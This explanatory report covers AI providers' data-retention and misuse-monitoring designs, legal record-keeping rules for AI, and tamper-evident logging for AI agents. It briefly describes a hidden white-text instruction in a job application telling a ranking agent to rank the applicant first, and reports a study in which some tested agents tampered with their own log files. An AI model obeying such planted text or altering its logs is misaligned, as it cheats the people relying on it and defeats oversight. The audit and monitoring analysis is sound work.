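On August 19, OpenAI said it would keep offering zero data retention (ZDR) for its most capable models. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related requests. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by the AI consultancy Convective, describes how it works. When a classifier flags an exchange, or a sampling rule selects one, the system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's own cloud storage. The record expires after 30 days, and the customer must not shorten that period. OpenAI keeps an index entry that shows where the record is, but no copy of the record. If the system finds a problem, OpenAI learns its category and severity and can use them to decide whether to act against the account.

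This store contains only flagged or sampled exchanges, so it probably would not include the kettle email. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade-press report, cites the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia, who says the system is a way to detect misuse, not a forensic record, and that OpenAI has never claimed it is one. He thinks ZDR moves the burden of investigation to the customer.

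Anthropic announced its own version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on September 1, after consulting more than 100 customers. A business can store its activity data in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems examine a rolling window of that data for signs such as stolen credentials or attempts to develop cyberweapons. They send any warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate. Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options, so an EFS customer may not have all three.

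Until EFS was ready, Anthropic let eligible businesses use Fable 5 and 5.1, and later 5.2, with ZDR in their own internal applications. This is hard to reconcile with its statement in August that retention was essential. Anthropic could reply that it chose these businesses, still checked each request in real time and could end the arrangement after misuse, but checking requests one at a time is a poor defence against thieves using enterprise customers' credentials, which Anthropic had said was happening.

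### What was in operation by December 2026

EFS was in public beta by November 24, according to *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026). It worked on Anthropic's own platform and through Amazon's and Google's clouds, while support for Microsoft Foundry was still to come. When the monitoring finds a possible threat, it creates a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or responses. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud company runs the monitoring and the data stay in that company's environment, according to Pogorelec.

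OpenAI began a phased release of Private Safety Processing on September 22. OpenAI's terms also let it impose two arrangements on particular customers after written notice. The table shows what applies to each company's most capable models.

| Arrangement | Where the content is | Whose staff can read it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, standard rule | With Anthropic or the cloud company | A few approved reviewers, for example after a flag | In force since June 9 |
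| Anthropic, temporary ZDR | Not stored by the provider | Only the customer's, if the customer keeps a copy | For eligible customers since September 1 |
| Anthropic, EFS with customer storage | In the customer's cloud account | The customer's | Public beta |
| OpenAI, ZDR with Private Safety Processing | In the customer's cloud account | The customer's, and OpenAI's if the customer shares it | Phased release since September 22 |
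| OpenAI, Private Retention | Encrypted on servers that OpenAI manages | Nobody at OpenAI, unless the law requires it | OpenAI can apply it to particular customers |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | With OpenAI | OpenAI's, for flagged content | OpenAI can apply it where there is a severe risk |

A promise that a provider's staff cannot read customers' text is weaker than a promise that its software cannot. Monitoring software has to decrypt the text to analyse it, wherever the text is stored, so customers have to trust that the software does only what the provider claims. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, the head of OpenAI's private infrastructure team, discusses two techniques that could reduce the need for this trust. Confidential computing runs software in a protected part of the processor whose memory the machine's owner cannot read. Remote attestation gives the customer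 hardware-backed proof of which version of the software is running. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges. An update, for instance, changes the program that the customer had checked.

### Who should hold the record?

A provider can keep the full content, keep only flags and scores, leave the content with the customer, or keep only summaries of how large groups of people use its models. These designs suit different purposes.

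| Design | Can it find misuse across requests? | Can an outside investigator reconstruct an incident? | Who can delete the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider keeps content | Yes, within the retention period and across accounts | Largely, if the provider gives access in time | The provider |
| Provider keeps flags or scores | Yes, if single requests look at least slightly suspicious | No | The provider |
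| Customer keeps content | Yes, within one customer's data; across customers only if the software can compare them | Only with the customer's help or a court order, and only for what the customer stored | The customer |
| Provider keeps aggregate summaries | Only patterns that involve many conversations | No | The provider, which may already have deleted the conversations |

Several scores together can reveal much more about a customer than one score. Suppose one customer in 10,000 is an attacker, and a particular score is four times as common on attackers' requests as on everyone else's. After one request with that score, the chance that the customer is an attacker is only about 0.04%. After seven, it is about 62% if the scores are independent. In practice they are not, because a company testing its own security would also produce one suspicious score after another. The provider would need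 the text of the requests to tell the tester from the attacker, and to search old sessions for a kind of misuse that nobody had thought of when the classifier scored them, as Anthropic did with its 481 million transcripts.

Aggregate summaries reveal the least about individuals. Clio, a system that Anthropic described in 2024, uses a model to summarise conversations, groups similar ones and gives analysts a description of each group. It leaves out very small groups to protect privacy. Clio could show that many accounts were sending nearly identical requests for spam. But if the shop's agent made one wrong refund, the summary might at most contain a group called "handling customer complaints".

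If the customer keeps the content, an investigator who wants to know whether a fault in a model affected 500 businesses has to ask all 500 for records. If someone sues the provider, the evidence may belong to a company outside the case. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* noted in September that neither provider had addressed whether a court could obtain logs held by customers in such a lawsuit.

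Accounts differ on how long EFS customers must keep their data. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that they store it under their own retention policies, while *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* says the 30-day requirement remains. Even if the contract sets a fixed period, an administrator who controls the storage account may be able to delete the files or make them unreadable by destroying the key. OpenAI should still be able to tell from its index that a record is missing, but it could not recover the text.

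### When the customer is the suspect

Storage under the customer's control works well when the customer is the victim. If a thief uses an employee's credentials at 3 a.m., the customer can check whether the employee was working, which the provider can't easily do. The customer is also well placed to investigate an employee who misuses the model, unless that employee runs the security team.

EFS works badly if the customer is the attacker. For example, a firm might present itself as a security consultancy and use Claude to break into other businesses. The warning would go to that firm, which would learn that the monitoring has flagged it and have a reason to delete the records. A business that has harmed someone by accident also has a reason to delete them, though a weaker one.

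OpenAI's design handles this case somewhat better because it also sends OpenAI a signal, and OpenAI can cut off the account. But the signal contains only a category and a severity. A customer can appeal by sharing the conversations, but a dishonest one can refuse, lose access and open another account elsewhere. In that case, OpenAI may have stopped the attack without learning who the victims were. Safety Retention would let OpenAI's staff read flagged content, but the customer receives written notice first, and conversations from before the change may exist only in the customer's storage.

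The 30-day rule is stronger here because Anthropic or the cloud company holds the text, so the suspect cannot delete it. The drawback is that it also holds every honest customer's conversations, to guard against a few dishonest customers.

A compromise would be to leave the files in the customer's account but stop the customer from deleting them early. Large cloud services offer storage locks that prevent even an administrator from deleting a file before a set date. The contract could also name an independent party that may open the files after a serious warning, without telling the customer first. Banks might accept this more readily than review by the provider, since they could agree in advance on the party and on what counts as serious. The customer would still have to hand over a decryption key at the start, because it could otherwise withhold the key once it came under suspicion.

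### How much detection does ZDR cost?

Both companies argue that checks on single requests miss serious misuse. The examples make this convincing but don't show how often it happens. Anthropic's announcement of EFS refers to "substantial evidence of attempted misuse" but does not say how many attacks Anthropic found only by comparing requests, or how many of those came from customers who would otherwise have had ZDR. OpenAI's announcement gives no detection rates for Private Safety Processing.

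A provider could measure the loss with conversations it already stores. It would run its detector on them twice, first on each request alone and then on all requests from the past 30 days together, and have people confirm the results. If the second run found 40 real attacks and the first found 25 of them, checking requests individually would have missed 15, or 37.5%. Repeating the test with windows of 7 and 14 days would show whether a month is necessary. If a 7-day window caught 39 of the 40, it would be hard to justify keeping everyone's conversations for another 23 days.

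The test would miss any attack that neither run detected, and customers with ZDR may behave differently from those without it. It should also count false alarms, since comparing more requests creates more chances to link innocent ones by mistake. Even so, published results would help a bank decide whether to let a provider store its data, and would show how much protection Anthropic gave up when it offered temporary ZDR in September.

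## What do laws and proposed rules require to be logged and kept?

A bank and its model provider can decide by contract who stores the bank's prompts, but both must still follow the record-keeping laws that apply to them. Few of those laws are specifically about AI. The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed logging rules, but they will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. In the United States, prosecutors have begun to ask what records a company kept about its AI systems, although no general federal law specifies what records companies must keep.

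### What high-risk systems must be able to record

The AI Act's logging rules cover only the systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring, exams and border control. Annex I lists EU laws on products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices and lifts. An AI system that is a safety component of one of these products can also be high-risk. The shop's refund agent probably fits neither list, in which case these rules don't require the shop to log anything.

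An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires such a system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over its lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying situations in which the system could become a risk or change substantially, helping the provider monitor the system after selling it, and helping the deployer monitor it in use.

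For most systems, Article 12 gives no more detail than this. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the Act prescribes no fields for tool calls, memory writes or task handoffs between agents. The provider of the ranking agent would have to decide whether to log only "applicant 512, score 98" or the full text of the application as well. Only the full text would show that applicant 512 had hidden an instruction in white letters telling the agent to rank him first.

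Article 12 is more exact about remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a station's cameras with a police database. These systems must be able to log at least:

- the date and time at which each use starts and ends;
- the database that the system searched;
- the input data that led to a match;
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

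Suppose the cameras capture 40,000 faces in a day and the system reports 12 matches. The minimum log contains the images for those 12. If one match led the police to stop the wrong person, an investigator could compare the image with the database and find out who had confirmed the match. But if the system failed to recognise a wanted man, the log need not contain his image, and the investigator would have nothing to test. Privacy is a good reason for this limit, since nearly all of the other 39,988 images show passengers nobody was looking for.

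### Six months for logs and ten years for documents

Article 12 covers what a system can record. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs that the system generates "to the extent such logs are under their control", according to *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, a copy of the text from the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The retention period must suit the system's purpose and last at least six months, unless other EU or national law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise. Financial institutions under EU rules on internal governance keep the logs with their other regulatory records.

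Article 26(6) likewise requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Neither article specifies when the six months begin. The natural reading is that they run separately for each record from the day the system writes it, so a company that has used a system for three years would need to have only the latest six months of logs.

Article 18 requires the provider to keep three kinds of documents for ten years after the system goes on the market: the technical documentation, the records of its quality management, and the declaration that the system meets the rules. Suppose the ranking agent goes on sale on January 10, 2028, and rejects an applicant on March 1. The provider may be able to delete the log of that decision on September 1, 2028, but it must keep the description of the agent's design until January 10, 2038. A court hearing the applicant's case in 2030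 could therefore have a record of how the provider meant the agent to score applications, but no log showing how it scored hers.

The EU has postponed these duties, largely because the technical standards that companies need were late. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for the uses in Annex III and August 2, 2028, for the products under Annex I. Breaches can then bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Systems on the market by those dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, so some may run for years without the required logs.

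Because of the delay, the duty to report incidents applies before the duty to keep logs. Article 73, which requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, has applied since August 2, 2026, according to Pustozerova and colleagues. A provider may therefore have 15 days to report an incident even though the Act has never required it to keep the logs that could explain what happened. It is unclear how many providers are in this position, because the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are in the same chapter as the postponed duties.

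Providers of the most capable general-purpose models can also sign an EU code of practice, which commits them to keeping the information they gather about a serious incident for at least five years. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the code acknowledges that companies cannot rely on reconstructing the facts of an incident afterwards. The commitment helps later investigators only if the original logs still exist when the company recognises the incident and starts gathering information.

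### What the EU's articles leave out

The EU AI Act's logging articles set a minimum retention period for logs but barely address the other ways records go missing. Article 12 requires that a system allow logging, but a system can allow logging and still have a switch that turns it off. Articles 19 and 26(6) don't fill this gap because they cover only logs that the system has generated. The provider can close it by leaving out the switch or by requiring logging in its instructions for use, which deployers have to follow.

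The text does not mention truncation. A shortened entry is still a log, so a provider that stores only the first 1,000 characters of each application could argue that it has complied, even if the hidden instruction began at character 4,000. A regulator could reply that such a log does not help to identify risks, which is one of Article 12's purposes. The regulator's argument would be stronger for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the input data.

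The biometric list is also the only part that comes close to ruling out sampling, since it requires a record of "each use". For other systems, whether sampling is allowed depends largely on what counts as a relevant event. If the ranking agent handles 100,000 applications and the provider keeps records of a random 1%, the provider could claim that this is enough to monitor the system, even though 99,000 decisions have no record.

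A provider whose buffer overflows gets even less guidance. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which might extend to the logging software, but it does not settle whether the system should drop events, pause or report the gap. Other rules are more exact:

- UN Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that can keep themselves in a motorway lane, requires the data recorder to overwrite its oldest entries first when it is full, and the manufacturer to document its capacity.
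- A 2024 EU regulation on the cybersecurity of cloud companies and similar businesses requires redundant logging systems and independent checks that they are available.
- The US control AU-5 requires an alert when logging fails.

The phrase "under their control" probably leaves the largest gap for AI agents. Suppose a recruitment company builds the ranking agent on another firm's language model and sells it to an employer. The recruitment company is the provider of the high-risk system, the employer is the deployer, and the model firm is neither. If the model firm alone has the agent's full reasoning and deletes it after 30 days, nobody has broken Article 19 or 26(6).

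Article 25 partly addresses this by requiring the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its suppliers about the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The recruitment company could use that agreement to obtain the reasoning, or to make the model firm keep it for six months. The agreement should also name who keeps each log, because if each company believes the other is in control, both may let the records expire.

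### The standards that could fill the gaps

Technical standards may supply some of the missing detail. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, reached the formal draft stage in 2025. It covers the capabilities and requirements of logging systems and an information model, or common structure for event records. It is designed for use with a risk management system, so a provider's own risk assessment would influence what the provider logs.

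The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have worked on a European version of ISO/IEC 24970 and on a separate draft, prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Under the AI Act, once the European Commission has published a reference to a European standard in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a system that follows the standard meets the requirements it covers. An international standard does not create this presumption by itself. Companies can comply without following a European standard, but they then have to show that their systems meet the requirements.

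A standard could improve on Article 12 without any change to the law. The most useful additions for an investigator would be a marker on every shortened text, a count of dropped events and a record of the sampling rate. A standard that specified only the event format would make logs easier to combine but no more complete.

### Records of what people did

Many failures arise from what people do with an AI system's output, which an ordinary log may not record. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough to comply with Article 12 when people and AI systems share high-risk work. The paper proposes a minimum set of further records:

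- each time authority passes between a person and the system;
- the role the system was supposed to have and the role it actually played;
- the points at which a person checked its work;
- signs of whether the person and the system understood each other, and attempts to repair misunderstandings;
- who was responsible for the final decision.

In one of the paper's invented examples, a hiring process has an agent that ranks applicants and is supposed to advise, while a recruiter decides. The log might show that the agent gave 200 applicants low scores and that the recruiter rejected them all within ten minutes, an average of three seconds each. This suggests that he did not think about them. But it does not show whether he had read the applications the day before, or whether his manager had told him to follow the scores. Those facts determine whether the employer should retrain the recruiter,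 change its policy or leave both alone.

The other example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian case from 2024. The airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a cheaper bereavement fare after his trip, although the airline's policy did not allow this. A tribunal ordered the airline to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the answer, so he could prove what the chatbot had told him without any record of the airline's internal process. More detailed logs might have helped the airline find out why nobody had noticed the wrong advice, but the case does not show that Moffatt needed them.

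The paper's argument has a weakness as an interpretation of the law, because Article 12 requires a record of the people who verified a result only for remote biometric identification. If lawmakers had wanted the same for hiring, they could have added it. The argument works better as advice on what to log, because an investigator often cannot assign responsibility without knowing what the people involved saw and decided. However, these records can also affect employees' privacy. For example, an employer that logs how long a recruiter spends on each application is monitoring the recruiter, which data protection law restricts.

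### The US Justice Department's memorandum

US federal prosecutors consider a company's compliance programme when deciding whether to charge it and what penalty to seek. On December 3, 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for judging these programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. Attorney General Todd Blanche issued it as a nine-page memorandum.

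Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, reports that prosecutors are to evaluate whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of the instructions people gave, the decisions, warnings and actions around the system, and what the system itself did. They can also ask whether independent staff could reconstruct an agent's actions across different systems and outside companies, and whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins.

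Under the memorandum, prosecutors should examine choices such as zero data retention (ZDR). They are to consider whether the choice was reasonable given the risks, and whether the company kept other evidence. If the shop's provider stored nothing but the shop kept every transcript for a year, the shop could still account for the $480 refund. If neither kept anything, the shop would have to justify that. Privacy might be a convincing reason to keep nothing from a chatbot that discusses illnesses, but it is a weaker reason for an agent that makes payments. Robinson's questions to watch include how retention choices made to comply with privacy laws will be treated.

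The DOJ guidance does not impose a duty to log. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, quotes its statement that it "creates no new legal obligations" and does not require any particular record-keeping procedure. According to Robinson, deficient controls do not by themselves prove the intent that most crimes require, though there are exceptions, such as the Bank Secrecy Act. Prosecutors may also credit a company for a sensible programme that failed to prevent misconduct.

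Companies have a strong incentive to keep records. In 2023, the Justice Department added questions about whether companies preserve business messages that employees send through apps with automatic deletion. Under existing law, anyone who destroys records to obstruct a federal investigation can go to prison for up to 20 years.

The memorandum sets no retention period, so a company cannot tell in advance whether prosecutors will consider 30 days reasonable. Prosecutors usually have five years to bring federal charges, ten times the EU's minimum retention period for logs. A cautious company might keep short records of an agent's payments and contracts for five years and the full transcripts for less time.

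### The White House Accord

The Justice Department's memorandum also refers to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that President Trump and six AI companies signed on September 29, 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes its four layers. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that these controls work, have an external auditor or evaluator assess them, and make an independent board committee responsible for oversight.

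None of the four layers requires keeping logs for a set time, but all of them depend on logs. For example, an auditor could find a failure like the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biological weapons safeguards by checking whether the expected records exist.

The Jerusalem Post's *Trump administration officials meet with signers of AI accord* (2026) reports that on December 3 the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by December 31, and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. The Next Web's *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (2026) adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. This makes retention more important. If an auditor starts work in March and the company deletes its monitoring records after 30 days, nearly all of January's records will be gone. The companies could prevent this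 by including a retention period in their January standards.

### When a prompt is a federal record

US government agencies may delete federal records only on approved schedules. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026), sent to agencies on August 21, explains which AI material falls under this rule. Using an AI tool does not by itself create a federal record. Prompts and answers are likely to be records if staff save them in an agency system and use them for official business, for example by relying on them in a decision. If an employee asks a chatbot questions for a paper and never uses the answers, the questions and answers are probably not records.

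A federal agency might log everything its employees do with an AI tool. According to the National Archives, merely keeping this audit trail in the AI system does not make it a federal record, but it becomes one if, for instance, the security department copies part of it to investigate an employee. By then the trail may no longer exist, because agencies can delete material that is not a record without an approved schedule. Some tools also let users turn the trail off.

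An agency may discard some material quickly even when it counts as a record. It may discard a transitory record, which it needs for less than 180 days and not for any financial or legal obligation, as soon as it no longer needs it. It may discard an intermediary record, which staff use to create another record, once the later record exists. Other work follows the usual retention schedule for its type, so the agency keeps a report written with AI for as long as any other report of its kind.

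*Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* (Ramzanali and Mullins, 2026) warns that agencies shield their decisions from oversight when they fail to create records of their AI interactions. The National Archives' position is reasonable for casual research, since agencies do not have to keep every employee's rough notes either, but it is less convincing for agents. The five common uses in its guidance, such as summarising documents and preparing first drafts, all leave a person to act on the result. If an agent cancels someone's benefits by itself, its log may be the only explanation of the decision. The agency's reliance on the agent should make that log a federal record, but staff would have to arrange in advance for an agency system to capture it.

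Agencies have had firmer instructions about ordinary security logs. In 2021 the White House budget office told them to keep most of these logs searchable for 12 months, then in cheaper storage for another 18 months. Such logs can show which websites an agent contacted, but not what text it read.

Federal law also requires agencies to report any unlawful or accidental destruction of records to the National Archives. Most other rules on AI logs have no such requirement. But this duty, too, covers only records, so an agency may not have to report the loss of an audit trail that no one had yet used for official business.

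### Four years for hiring decisions in California

Since October 1, 2025, California has required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for at least four years. The rule covers the data that went into a hiring or promotion decision and the results, such as scores and rankings. The four years start when the employer creates the record or makes the decision, whichever is later. If someone files a complaint, the employer must keep the relevant records until the case ends.

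Applicants and employees generally have three years to complain to the state's civil rights agency, so the data should still exist a year after that deadline. Basing the retention period on the latest likely complaint makes more sense than choosing a round number. The general federal rule requires private employers to keep personnel records for only one year.

The California rule is less clear about how much of an agent's work an employer must keep. A score of 34 out of 100 plainly results from the system. The agent's reasoning and tool calls arguably do too, but an employer that buys the agent as a service may never receive them, so it should ask for them in the contract.

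Another California law, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest AI models to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days of discovering them. It sets no retention period for logs, so a developer might report an incident on time after the most useful records had expired.

### China and South Korea

Since June 2017, China's Cybersecurity Law has required network operators to keep network logs for at least six months. These logs record how a network is operating and any security events, and they might not include the text of prompts and answers. China's rules for generative AI services prohibit providers from unlawfully retaining prompts and usage records that could identify someone.

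AI services in China generally have to put a visible label on synthetic content that could mislead people, but a user can ask for content without one. Since September 1, 2025, a provider that agrees to such a request has had to keep logs with information about the recipient for at least six months. These logs would help the authorities trace a fake video to the account that requested it, but they would not show why an agent took a harmful action.

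South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on January 22, 2026, covers "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care, energy and hiring. Companies that provide these systems must keep documents showing what they did to make them safe and reliable, and the implementing decree sets the retention period at five years. Like Article 18 of the EU AI Act, this duty covers documents about the system, not logs of what it did.

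### Changes on the way

A new EU Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from December 9, 2026, could increase manufacturers' risk of liability when logs are missing. It covers software, including AI, that goes on the market after that date. If someone harmed by a product presents a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. However, the duty covers only evidence at the manufacturer's disposal, which may not include a log already deleted on schedule. The directive may therefore do more to discourage companies from hiding logs than from deleting them early.

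The European Commission proposed stronger powers in a separate AI Liability Directive, but withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have let courts order companies to preserve evidence about high-risk systems, and presume that a company that disobeyed had breached its duty of care.

In the United States, most of the changes under discussion would revise guidance rather than create new duties. The National Archives is considering new retention schedules for training data and agencies' AI policies. The Justice Department's task force may revise its memorandum as the technology changes. The Accord's signatories left open the possibility of turning their commitments into law, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

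The table compares the main rules and commitments.

| Rule | Who keeps what | For how long | Applies from | Must they report lost records? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 19 | Providers of high-risk systems: logs under their control | At least 6 months | December 2, 2027 (Annex III); August 2, 2028 (Annex I) | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(6) | Deployers of high-risk systems: logs under their control | At least 6 months | Same dates | No |
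| EU AI Act, Article 18 | Providers of high-risk systems: technical and quality documents | 10 years after the system goes on the market | Same dates | No |
| US Justice Department memorandum | Companies: no required records, but prosecutors assess what they kept | No set period | December 3, 2026 | No |
| White House Accord | Six AI companies: no specific logs | No set period | Signed September 29, 2026; minimum internal standards due January 31, 2027 | No |
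| US Federal Records Act | Agencies: AI material that qualifies as a record | Depends on the record; some can go as soon as the agency no longer needs them | Already in force; AI guidance from August 21, 2026 | Yes, if the destruction was unlawful or accidental |
| California employment rules | Employers: data from automated decisions | At least 4 years | October 1, 2025 | No |
| China's Cybersecurity Law | Network operators: network logs | At least 6 months | June 1, 2017 | No |
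| China's labelling rules | AI services: logs of who received unlabelled content | At least 6 months | September 1, 2025 | No |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Providers of high-impact AI: documents on safety measures | 5 years | January 22, 2026 | No |

The last column describes each rule by itself, but other laws can add a duty to report. Under the GDPR, the accidental loss of personal data is a breach, which an organisation must report to the regulator within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. If a failed disk destroyed the only copy of the ranking agent's logs, the employer might have to report the loss. If a full buffer dropped the same events before the system stored them, the duty probably would not apply, although an investigator would be missing the same evidence.

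## How can an operator show that nothing is missing from a log?

An operator can report lost records only if it knows they are gone, and an outside auditor will want more than the operator's word that none are. "The log is complete" combines three claims, each of which needs different evidence:

- nobody has altered the stored records;
- nobody has removed a record since the system stored it;
- the system recorded every relevant event in the first place.

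If the approval for the $480 refund is missing, for example, either of the last two claims could be false. An employee may have deleted the approval, or the approval system may never have sent it to the log. Mathematical tools can give strong evidence that stored records are unaltered and still present, but only evidence from outside the log can show that the log includes every event.

Zhao cites a financial auditing standard that makes a similar distinction between occurrence (the events in the books really happened) and completeness (the books contain every event). A claim of completeness also needs a scope, because nobody can check a claim as broad as "our log is complete". For example, an auditor with the payment company's records can check whether the log contains every refund the agent made in March.

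### Numbering and chaining the records

The simplest tool is a sequence number. If a log contains records 1, 2, 4 and 5, record 3 is missing. This only reveals losses that happen after the numbers are assigned. If the agent's software numbers each event as it happens, a buffer that later drops events leaves gaps in the numbering. But if the storage system numbers events on arrival, the events that reach it get consecutive numbers, and the numbering doesn't show the loss.

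Programs running in parallel can also disrupt the numbering. If two programs both read 99 as the last record number, both may write a record 100, and one can overwrite the other. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) examines whether an agent's log stays complete under real load, whereas most earlier work focuses on making logs immutable.

Sequence numbers don't protect the content of a record, and anyone who can edit the log can renumber it. A hash chain makes both kinds of tampering harder to hide. A hash function, H, turns any data into a short code, and even a tiny change to the data gives a different code. With each record i, the system stores h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i), starting from a fixed h(0), so each value depends on record i and all the records before it.

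The table shows what happens if someone deletes record 3 of the refund's log.

| Record | Content | Stored value | Result of the check after the deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer's email | h(1) = H(h(0), record 1) | Matches |
| 2 | Database query | h(2) = H(h(1), record 2) | Matches |
| 3 | Database result | h(3) = H(h(2), record 3) | Deleted |
| 4 | Payment of $480 | h(4) = H(h(3), record 4) | Fails: the checker computes H(h(2), record 4) |
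| 5 | Reply to the customer | h(5) = H(h(4), record 5) | Matches if the checker resumes from the stored h(4) |

If someone had edited record 3 instead, the check would have failed at record 3. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a proposed system for controlling what agents may do, combines the chain with sequence numbers. Its checking program distinguishes a gap in the numbers, a wrong link to the previous record and a changed record.

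Someone can delete records from the end of a chain without breaking it. If they delete records 4 and 5, the first three still pass every check, and the agent seems never to have made the payment. Someone who controls the whole log can also delete record 3 and recalculate h(4) and h(5) to produce a new chain without errors. Signing the log doesn't help if the same person holds the signing key.

An operator can fix this by anchoring the log, which means giving the latest hash to someone outside the operator's control. If an auditor already holds h(5), neither the shortened log nor the recalculated one will match it.

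Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested these weaknesses on a log of 10,000 simulated agent events. They deleted an event at each of ten positions, and the chain alone exposed every deletion except the one at the end of the log. They also tested ten forks, in which an operator keeps two internally consistent versions of the log to show to different people. Anchoring exposed all ten forks, which the chain alone had missed.

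An anchor protects only the records that existed when the operator lodged it. If the operator lodges a hash every 100 events and the agent produces one event per second, an intruder can still rewrite up to the last 100 seconds of records. An intruder who has taken over the computer can also write false new entries, and no anchor can correct them.

### Proofs for very large logs

To check one record against the latest hash in a chain, an auditor needs every record after it. With a Merkle tree, the auditor needs much less data. The software hashes each record, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains.

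*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, an experimental internet specification by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, uses such trees to log the certificates that authenticate websites. In one example, the log has seven records. To prove that it contains the fourth, the operator supplies an inclusion proof made up of three hashes: one for record 3, one for records 1 and 2 together, and one for records 5 to 7. The auditor combines the hash of record 4 with the first of these, the result with the second, and that result with the third. If the final hash equals the root, record 4 is in the log and unaltered.

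A consistency proof shows that the current log still contains all of an older one. Suppose the auditor noted the root when the log had four records. The operator now supplies the hash for records 5 to 7, and the auditor combines it with the old root and checks that the result is the new root. If the operator has changed or deleted any of the first four records, it can't supply a hash that produces the new root.

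Doubling the size of the log adds about one hash to an inclusion proof. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) needed about 3 KB to prove that an event was in a log of 80 million events. With a hash chain, the proof would contain 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 MB. Small proofs also help privacy, because the shop could prove that the refund record is genuine without revealing other customers' records.

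Crosby and Wallach extended the tree so that an auditor can also check search results. The shop could store the amount of each branch's largest refund alongside that branch's hash. If an auditor asked for all refunds above $200, the shop would return them with proof that every branch it left out had a maximum of $200 or less. This would stop an operator from secretly withholding matches. The method works only for features the operator chose in advance, and it assumes that the programs submitting events label them correctly.

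These proofs are useful only if someone asks for them, since, as Crosby and Wallach point out, nobody can detect tampering in a log that nobody examines. An operator might also give different roots to an auditor and a customer, a weakness that Laurie and colleagues acknowledge in their design. The auditor and the customer can catch this by comparing roots, or the operator can publish each root where everyone finds the same one. *Right to History* (2026) applies this kind of log to the actions of AI agents on a computer's operating system.

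### Storage that refuses changes

A hash can show that a record is missing but can't restore it. Append-only storage is meant to prevent the loss by accepting new records and blocking edits and deletions. Examples include write-once disks, locked cloud storage and a Linux setting that lets programs add to a file but not overwrite it. Pirch and colleagues tampered with the log files of three of the four agents they tested, so the log should be stored where the agent can't change it.

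The protection depends on whoever controls the storage, since a Linux administrator can switch the setting off again. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that an append-only log inside the operator's own systems still requires outsiders to trust the operator. Locked storage and an outside anchor work well together because the storage preserves the records and the anchor lets an outsider check them.

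### Why an intact log can still be incomplete

If the payment call never reached the logging software, the chain would link the database result directly to the reply, and every check would succeed. Zhao's proof about identical records applies here, because leaving out an action changes neither the signed entries nor an outside checkpoint of them. Zhao also reports an experiment by Dai and colleagues, who planted 28 omissions and false entries in the log that an agent's own software kept. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

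The Agent Flight Recorder paper explicitly excludes completeness from the system's goals. It suggests that remote attestation could one day show that every tool call passes through an unmodified recording program, but it does not implement this.

*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) proves that in its framework the log gains exactly one entry each time the framework approves, rejects or escalates a proposed action. As long as the real software matches the mathematical model, the framework cannot make a decision without recording it. The proof does not cover tool calls that another program makes with the same password.

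Certificate Transparency instead aims to make unlogged certificates useless. Web browsers are eventually meant to refuse any certificate that isn't in a log, so the companies that issue certificates will have to log them all. The shop could similarly make unlogged refunds fail if its payment company agreed to refuse any refund request without a signed receipt from an independent log. This would not ensure a record of the steps before the payment, such as the database result.

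### Comparing the log with someone else's records

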